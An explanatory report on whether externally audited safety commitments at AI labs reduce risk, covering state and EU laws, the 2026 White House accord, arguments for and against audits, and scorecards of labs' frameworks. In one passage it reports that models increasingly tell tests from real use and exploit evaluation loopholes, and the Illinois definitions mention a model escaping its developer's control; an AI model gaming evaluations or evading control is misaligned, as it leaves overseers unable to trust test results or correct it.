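# Do audited safety commitments at AI labs predict actual risk reduction?

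## What an audited safety commitment is, and what it would have to predict

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer (or "lab") states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, when most such risk management was voluntary. Several governments have since started to require frameworks by law, and some also ask for someone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. An audited commitment is a published safety promise whose fulfilment an outside party has checked using non-public information. It is an open question whether passing such a check makes a lab any less dangerous.

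The contents of a framework are easiest to see in a statute that lists them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known by its bill number, SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers": companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must describe its approach to ten matters, and four of them do most of the work:

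- capability thresholds, meaning the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold;
- safeguards, which the act calls "mitigations": misuse filters, access limits, security controls and the like;
- decision rules, meaning how the company reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it widely in-house.

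The rest includes protecting the model's files from theft, responding to incidents, and deciding who inside the company is responsible for all of this. Under the act, a risk is "catastrophic" only if the model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

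Under the act, the company sets the thresholds and picks the tests. California's approach is similar. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. An auditor who checks a lab against its framework is therefore applying a standard that the lab wrote.

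### One commitment, from text to action

Commitments about biological weapons are the best example because companies have already had to act on them. In outline, the company commits that if testing cannot rule out that a model would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, it will release the model only with extra safeguards. Policy people call this an "if-then" commitment.

Before release, the company tests the model against the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies ran such tests, could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices build weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. Failing to rule out this help was enough to trigger the safeguards, even without proof that a model could provide it. The safeguards put more barriers between the models' knowledge and people who might misuse it.

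Testing involves a good deal of judgment. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, which is cautious because it risks overstating the model's dangerous capabilities rather than missing them. If a company counted refusals as failures, the same model would score lower and might never cross the company's threshold, and the company might still be following its framework to the letter. Testing has also become less reliable in general. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

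An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, that the result met the condition, and that the filter went live, and still not know whether the filter stops anyone.

### Audit, evaluation, inspection, certification

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for what each kind of check could tell anyone about danger.

An audit examines a company to check whether it keeps its commitments. California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces as enacted, defines the audits it covers as assessments of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs in order to comply with state law.

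A third-party evaluation is an outsider's test of a model's capabilities or safeguards. The Illinois act treats it separately from the compliance audit. One provision requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its mitigations, and a separate subsection requires the yearly audit. A lab that faithfully follows weak thresholds gets a clean audit but may still release a dangerous model, and one that skips half its promised tests deserves a bad audit even if an evaluator finds its model harmless.

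An inspection is a visit by a government officer who can order repairs and impose penalties. None of the American measures described below creates such inspections for AI labs. The European Union comes closest. Martino Lena writes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

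Certification is a private auditor's statement that an organisation's management system meets a standard. Under an early draft of California's SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves among the bill's superseded versions, private bodies would have certified AI models and applications rather than management systems. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped both the certification scheme and the presumption. In the final law, the fact that a developer has had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so the court decides how much the audit proves.

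### Who requires an audit, and from when

Illinois was the first state to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes disclosure from verification, explaining that California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and publish the findings, while Illinois also requires an outside check.

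The Illinois act requires the developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's framework section, which, among other things, obliges the developer to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and describes the audit method. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send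 the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor may also recommend improvements, but the act doesn't require the developer to adopt them. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

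California covers safety commitments and audits in separate laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, but not to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for approving "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risk and independence from the companies they assess. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law does not require developers to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

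AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public registry of auditors and then bar anyone outside it from selling these audits. A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban to the twelve months after the audit, but the digest of the enacted bill includes no such period.

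Virginia is at the earliest stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that favours such audits, expects legislators to take up a bill in early 2027.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. The White House unveiled an accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the time, the White House was considering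 whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The September text had no dates. The deadlines were set in early December, when the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. The pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors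 to complete any work.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Must a lab have an audit? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | CalMatters |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | GovBuddy |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 1 January 2029, and unregistered auditors barred from then | No | CalMatters |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | Yes, yearly, once the duty starts | Illinois General Assembly |
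| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; study under way | No | Transparency Coalition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | Martino Lena |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditor to be hired by 31 December 2026 | Promised, not required | Stan |

The Illinois act's whistleblower protections and its requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Federal requirements may follow. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make labs embed outside evaluators in their development process, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside teams with "employee-like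 access" to verify that companies keep their safety commitments.

Very few framework audits exist, and these American laws required none of them. Anyone who claims today that audited labs are safer, or no safer, is arguing mostly from other industries and first principles.

### Predicting safety and causing it

If audits are introduced and the labs that pass have fewer serious incidents, the audits may have made those labs safer. The difference could also be a selection effect, in which careful labs are the ones that seek and pass audits, and would have had few incidents anyway.

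A little notation keeps the two apart. For any lab, write $R_1$ for the risk it would pose with an audit and $R_0$ for the risk it would pose without one. We only ever see one of the two. The gap in average risk between audited and unaudited labs then splits exactly into two parts:

$$E[R_1 \mid \text{audited}] - E[R_0 \mid \text{unaudited}] = E[R_1 - R_0 \mid \text{audited}] + \big(E[R_0 \mid \text{audited}] - E[R_0 \mid \text{unaudited}]\big)$$

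The term with $R_1 - R_0$ is the audit's effect on the labs that had one. The bracket at the end is the selection effect, which is how much audited and unaudited labs would have differed with no audits. Audits *predict* safety if the left-hand side is negative, but they *cause* it only if the $R_1 - R_0$ term is negative.

Selection can also bias the comparison against audits. A lab that has just had an embarrassing incident may hire auditors to reassure the public, so audited labs could look worse than unaudited ones even if every audit reduced risk.

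An insurer setting a premium or a hospital choosing a supplier only needs audits to predict which labs are safer. A legislature that requires every lab to buy an audit needs the audits to cause labs to become safer, because the requirement covers careless labs as well as careful ones. Once every large developer has an audit, having one no longer distinguishes between them, so any predictive value has to come from what the auditors write. In Illinois, the main finding will be whether a developer "substantially complied", which is a coarse measure if most of them do.

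### Why residual risk is the thing to watch

Under a typical framework, a lab promises to add safeguards once a dangerous capability appears, not to keep capability down. The lab could keep every such promise while its models became more capable each month. For most commitments, then, checking whether the models themselves are becoming less able to help with a weapon or break into a network is the wrong test.

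The better outcome to predict is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. It can fall even as capability rises, as in this invented example. Suppose an old model with no filter gives a would-be weapon-maker a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt. A new model would raise that to 4 in 1,000, but the company adds a filter that blocks nineteen attempts in twenty. The chance per attempt is then 0.2 in 1,000, four-fifths lower than with the old model, even though capability has quadrupled.

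If the filter blocks only half the attempts, the chance is 2 in 1,000, double the old model's, even though the company has kept its promise to add a filter. An auditor who checks compliance would give both versions the same mark.

The weak filter still halves the danger that the new model would pose without a filter. "Risk reduction" can therefore be measured against last year's risk or against the risk of the same model without the safeguard. A commitment can make a model safer than it would otherwise be, even if overall risk is higher than last year. The fair comparison for an audit is the same lab with the same model but no auditor.

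Some commitments are exceptions. A company that promises to hold back a model until adequate safeguards exist is promising to withhold capability, so a capable model on general release is direct evidence that the company broke its promise.

### From promise to harm: five links

For an audited commitment to reduce harm in the usual way, the lab must make a promise and keep it, the auditor must report truthfully on whether it did, the lab must fix any faults the auditor finds, and these actions must reduce harm. The biological-weapons commitment can again serve as an example.

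For a safety commitment to reduce risk, the company first has to promise something that bears on the danger. If it sets its threshold so high that no plausible model reaches it, every later step can work perfectly without reducing risk. The company then has to keep the promise by running the tests and adding safeguards when the results warrant them. This is one of the better-documented steps, because outsiders have already scored companies' frameworks and compared some of them with the companies' conduct.

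Next, an auditor has to find out what happened and report it truthfully. That takes access, competence and a willingness to write unwelcome things about the company that pays the fee. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the audit's result helps, but it does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

An accurate report of a fault doesn't reduce risk until someone fixes the fault. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen listed included measurement standards, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix deficiencies. Bogen thinks evaluation risks becoming a "checkbox exercise" without them.

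The links do not always work in sequence. A company that expects an audit may fix lapses beforehand, so an audit can help it keep its commitments even if the report is bland and nobody acts on it. Expecting an audit can also do harm if staff learn to produce the documents auditors ask for and neglect safeguards that leave no paper trail.

The last link, from repaired safeguard to reduced harm, is the hardest to observe because the incidents that frameworks are meant to prevent are rare. A year without a mass-casualty event is likely whether a lab's safeguards are good or poor.

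## Three answers and the points on which they disagree

There are few serious AI incidents to count, so people argue about the value of audits mostly from how companies and auditors tend to behave. Some expect deep, independent audits to make labs safer, while others expect audits to produce paperwork and false reassurance. A third view, which underlies California's law, is that audits and disclosures mainly produce information, which reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

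### The case for deep, independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for auditing AI labs. It argues that a lab checking itself may not understand the dangers of a system it has only just built, and has commercial reasons to release the system anyway. Members of a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and a safety team facing a launch date can be pressured to narrow its checks or sign off early. An outside auditor brings different expertise and has no product to launch.

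Their proposed audit goes well beyond the one Illinois will require. The auditor would verify the company's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice, so it could tell the company that its framework is too weak. The auditor would have deep access to non-public information, and the audit would cover the whole company, including models used only in-house.

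They also hope that labs will invest in safeguards earlier when they know an audit is coming, and that auditors who work with several labs will spread good practices among them.

Brundage and colleagues add an economic argument. A careful lab spends money on safety, while a careless one can make the same claims for less. If customers can't tell them apart, the careful lab is at a disadvantage. A credible audit shows customers, investors and insurers the difference, so they can reward the safer lab. This works best if nearly every lab takes part, since otherwise the responsible ones pay for audits and the public is still exposed to risks from the rest.

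Publishing everything would not replace an audit, because some details would help people defeat the safeguards and others mean little to a non-specialist. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders have grounds to trust. The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels because how much outsiders should trust a conclusion depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigated. People also act on these conclusions. A hospital that trusts an audit may give a model more responsibility, and if the audit was wrong, more people are in danger than if nobody had done one.

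Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, defend a narrower measure, a voluntary review of whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an "adequacy review", which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk.

They still expect the narrower review to help, partly because staff take more care when they expect a check. A reviewer may also notice lapses the company has missed, and staff sometimes tell an outsider things they haven't told senior managers. The board benefits too, because directors may otherwise know little more than the public about whether engineers are following the framework.

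They also argue that published reviews could reduce the competitive pressure to release untested models. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released, so a lab that thinks its rivals are cutting corners has an excuse to do the same. The lab could learn from published reviews that its rivals aren't cutting corners.

Neither paper presents audits as enough on their own. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. They say audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives for companies to meet them, and they acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Some of Brundage's co-authors have a professional interest in the subject because they work at METR or Apollo Research, which Homewood and colleagues list as possible reviewers.

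### The case that audits produce paper and comfort

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the classic argument against relying on audits in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, which is about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors usually can't watch the work itself, so they examine the procedures, records, targets and sign-offs that the organisation uses to control it. To pass, the organisation has to produce these, and it gradually reshapes itself so that auditors can check it.

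Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In "decoupling", a compliance office keeps the auditor satisfied while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", staff absorb the audit's values and start to care most about whatever the auditor measures. Either way, the audit reassures outsiders, who have no independent way of knowing whether the reassurance is justified. When a scandal shows that it wasn't, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing.

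In an AI lab, colonisation might mean that staff complete the release checklist very carefully because the auditor asks whether they did. An engineer might have a vague worry about something odd the model did last week, but the checklist has no box for it and following it up would take days.

Some invented numbers show where Power and the supporters of audits part ways. Suppose a lab spends 100 staff-days a month on safety, 50 of them on work that leaves records and 50 on work that leaves almost none. An audit leads it to add 10 days and to move 20 days from unrecorded work to recorded work. The lab now spends 80 days on recorded work and 30 on the rest. If a recorded day reduces risk by $v$ and an unrecorded day by $u$, the total reduction changes by

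$$30v - 20u$$

The audit therefore helps only if $v$ is more than two-thirds of $u$. The lab is spending more on safety in total, and its records look much better, but it could have become more dangerous. Supporters of audits believe a good auditor asks for records of things that matter, which keeps $v$ high. If Power is right, $v$ tends to fall as staff learn what satisfies the auditor.

The supporters concede much of this. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target will work on the target and neglect what it was supposed to measure. They write that rigid audit standards invite box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop around for a favourable opinion. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed, updating the methods often, and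 having an oversight body inspect the auditors. A reader of Power would see that body as just another layer of auditing.

Other critics would object to AI evaluation even if every evaluator were excellent. Leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. These critics therefore say a company should have to show that its research is safe before it continues. Under an evaluation regime, the company continues until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Evaluators don't claim to certify models as safe. They also depend on the companies for access, and some used to work there. The critics add that evaluation uses money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding limits.

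People who defend evaluation reply that a law demanding proof of safety would need experts who can judge the proof, and that evaluators are building that expertise now. The history of medicines gives both sides some support. Brundage and colleagues recount that approval before sale became mandatory for pharmaceuticals only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. That supports the critics' view that the seller should have to prove safety, but it also suggests that such a rule is hard to get before a disaster.

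The strength of the burden-of-proof objection depends on how the commitment is worded. If a lab promises safeguards once tests *show* that a model is dangerous, the critics are right about where the burden lies. In the biological-weapons example, companies added safeguards because they couldn't *rule out* the danger, so some of the burden was already on them. A compliance audit doesn't change where the framework puts the burden. The critics' complaint is therefore mainly about what labs promise, and only an audit that also assesses whether those promises are adequate could address it.

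### The case that audits produce information

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits and shutdown mechanisms and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for recommendations.

One answer comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the source of "trust but verify". It argues that governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. It therefore recommends policies that produce evidence by having companies disclose information and outsiders check it.

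The report's cautionary examples are tobacco and oil. Companies in both industries had internal research on the harm their products could do but emphasised uncertainty in public. Outside assessment could have given governments and consumers that evidence sooner. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

They see transparency as a means to an end. They address the charge of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more and more while nothing substantive changes. They argue that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and campaigners apply pressure alongside governments, and that governments should also have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. The plan matters more than the public pressure, since without it the critics' charge would be accurate.

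They also say that government officials might use the information to decide whether to buy an AI system, legislators to decide whether a new rule is necessary, and regulators to decide where to spend a limited enforcement budget. Even an audit that finds no breach could be useful to a regulator, for instance by showing which safeguards every lab has and which only one has built.

To illustrate this view with more invented numbers, suppose auditors find 80% of a lab's serious faults and the lab fixes a tenth of those, which removes 8% of the total. If the auditors found every fault, that would rise to only 10%, whereas persuading or forcing the lab to fix half of what they already find would raise it to 40%. When few findings lead to repairs, deeper audits are a poor use of additional money.

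SB 53, the law that followed, adopted the recommendations on disclosure more fully than those on verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the official analysis of the bill, describes a "very light-touch approach". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on accountability, partly because it doesn't require an independent audit. Singer and colleagues see the law more favourably, as a first step that generates evidence for later laws, but they agree that California still has to strengthen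 its system for evaluating AI.

### What each view predicts

All three groups expect labs to produce more safety documents once audits begin, so a rise in documents can't show which group is right. They disagree about what else will happen.

| View | What its holders should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep audits reduce risk | Deeper audits find more faults and lead to more repairs, even at labs that didn't volunteer | Deep audits change little, or audited labs are safer only because they were careful already |
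| Audits produce paper and comfort | Records and pass rates improve, but independent measures of danger don't | Danger falls on a measure that the lab wasn't preparing for |
| Audits produce information | Equally good audits have different effects, depending on who can act on the findings | Labs make the same repairs whether or not anyone outside can respond |

Each view can be right about different audits. A three-week document check might produce only paperwork, while a year-long audit inside the company might find a serious fault that nobody can force the company to fix. Averaging over everything called an "audit" would hide these differences, so the useful comparisons are between deep and shallow audits, and between findings with and without consequences.

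### Five disputed questions

**Are promises kept?** If labs already keep nearly all their published commitments, compliance audits can improve little. Frequent, clear breaches would show that audits could help. The commitments may also be too vague to break. Homewood and colleagues point to Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which is true whether or not the company asks anyone. They recommend that companies name the conditions that trigger a consultation. If most commitments are this loose, the sceptics have the stronger case about audits of today's frameworks, but audits of better frameworks might still work.

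**Do auditors report the truth?** An auditor wants to keep a large client but also to protect its reputation, and Homewood and colleagues acknowledge both incentives. A back-check, in which someone else independently measures the same thing, can show which incentive is stronger. If the two measurements agree closely, readers should trust audits more. If the second measurement regularly shows worse results, the next question is whether reports become more accurate when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. If they do, a legislature can fix the problem by requiring that arrangement. If auditors remain too lenient under every arrangement, Power's criticism looks much stronger.

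**Can auditors see what matters?** An audit report can be accurate about everything it covers and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". The auditor might examine a well-protected public chatbot while staff use an internal version with wider permissions, or the company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Staff may also withhold concerns. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything, and that a record of a known danger left unaddressed could help someone sue the company for negligence. Researchers could test for these problems by checking whether earlier audits covered the systems involved in serious incidents and near misses. If the incidents repeatedly involve systems that auditors never saw, even accurate reports should not reassure anyone.

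**Are faults fixed?** Supporters of deep audits expect companies to fix many faults once managers and directors know about them. People who hold the information view expect fewer repairs unless a customer, regulator or court can make delay expensive. Even the supporters' proposals differ on whether failing a review should delay a company's actions. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" version in which it delays nothing and a "comprehensive" version in which the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Similar repair rates with and without outside pressure would favour the supporters of deep audits, and a large gap would favour the information view. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to repair some faults before publication, so a researcher measuring repair rates would need the auditor's first list of findings as well as the final report.

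**Does harm fall?** The most persuasive evidence would come from randomly choosing which organisations are audited and then measuring harm in a way that neither they nor the auditors control. A clear fall in harm would move a fair reader a long way towards the supporters' view, even if nobody could tell which step caused it. If the records improved but harm stayed the same, and the study was large enough to detect a realistic effect, the sceptics would have the stronger argument. Evidence of success at the earlier steps counts for less, because labs could fix every fault the auditors found without reducing harm if those faults were not the dangerous ones.

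## Whether labs keep the commitments they publish

Governments collected safety promises from AI companies before any law required a safety framework. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple signed the following year, but the White House didn't set up any way to check whether the companies kept them. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangers ("red-teaming"), to guard model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and to report what their models can and can't do.

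In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from public documents whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Thin or absent evidence earned nothing, and press reports and leaks didn't count.

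Two of the researchers scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. One commitment, for example, is to "empower" trust and safety teams. The researchers decided that a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and the start-up Inflection met that standard.

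The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The early signatories had slightly longer to publish, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. A company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway, so the scores can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

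| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score overstates the industry's performance because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result. All 16 companies report their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps them market the models.

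Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper gives two averages for this because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. It lists Palantir among the companies with no points but gives it full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies published no adequate evidence that they protect their weights. Some may protect them well without disclosing how, and a few barely develop models.

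Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because a reward only works if people know about it. Salesforce claimed credit for its existing reward programme, but the researchers gave it no point because it hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Frontier safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House commitments, but they can be just as hard to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management and helped the Emirati company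 G42 write one of the twelve frameworks.

Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

One criterion, on pausing, shows how the researchers built these scores. It asks whether the framework has a clear policy of halting development when the company can't make its safeguards good enough. The scale runs from 0% for no mention, through 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderate one with important gaps, to 100% for an exemplary one. Nobody scored above 50% on this criterion, and the four companies that reached 50% had different gaps:

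- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, but didn't say whether it would withdraw models already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already deployed.
- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which might exclude a model no more dangerous than a rival's.
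- xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The researchers then took a weighted average of the criteria within each of four areas. Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them (the area that includes pausing), 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the four, 34%.

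### Promises that nobody can break

Suppose one company states in its framework that it "will pause training if the safeguards fail this test", and another states that it "may consider pausing if the safeguards prove inadequate". The first company breaks its commitment if it continues training after a failed test. An auditor would have to find the second compliant whatever it did, because "may" imposes no duty.

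A promise that a company "will" act doesn't help much if the condition for acting is vague. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them. Without such a limit, a company could install a filter that users often bypass and still call it adequate.

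Some commitments also let a lab lower its standards in response to its rivals' conduct. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to reduce its required safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous models without them. Companies have a reason to want this freedom, since a fixed rule could put a careful lab at a disadvantage while a careless one releases the same capability. But if several labs have such clauses, they can all lower their standards without any of them violating its own framework.

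### How much the scores can show

Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that companies had acted, and Stelling and colleagues looked for published descriptions of what companies would do. Neither team could see inside the companies, so a lab with excellent security that it never describes would score badly, and a lab with a well-written policy that staff ignore could score well on the framework assessment. As an example of poor follow-through, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

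The framework assessment also gives credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A company could get points for a clearly defined danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

The researchers suggest that low scores may be natural in a young field. Airlines and nuclear operators developed the practices behind the criteria over decades and through many accidents. This is a reasonable defence for some of the criteria. For example, nobody can yet reliably calculate the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the best available provisions for analysing risk together score only 39%.

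Immature science is a weaker defence for low scores on governance, where combining the frameworks' best provisions would give 75% but the median company scored 20%. Most of the twelve frameworks mention no executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could create both without any new science.

The 54% figure doesn't prove that a leading lab could do much better, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability. A company may find it easy to make ambitious promises when its models are unlikely to trigger them.

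Newer scorecards cover more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, rates nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on 37 indicators, ranging from whistleblower policies to safety benchmark results. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

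The index includes some measures closer to outcomes, such as how well models resist misuse on standard tests. But the institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, so a company's grade depends partly on who is grading.

Scorecards can disagree widely when they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the labs' frameworks and put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

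### Commitments that change before they bind

A company that expects to break a commitment can rewrite it first. xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare versions.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" show vetted outside teams unredacted documents |
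| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gives an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | The argument that a model is safe "will be updated" through red-teaming | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

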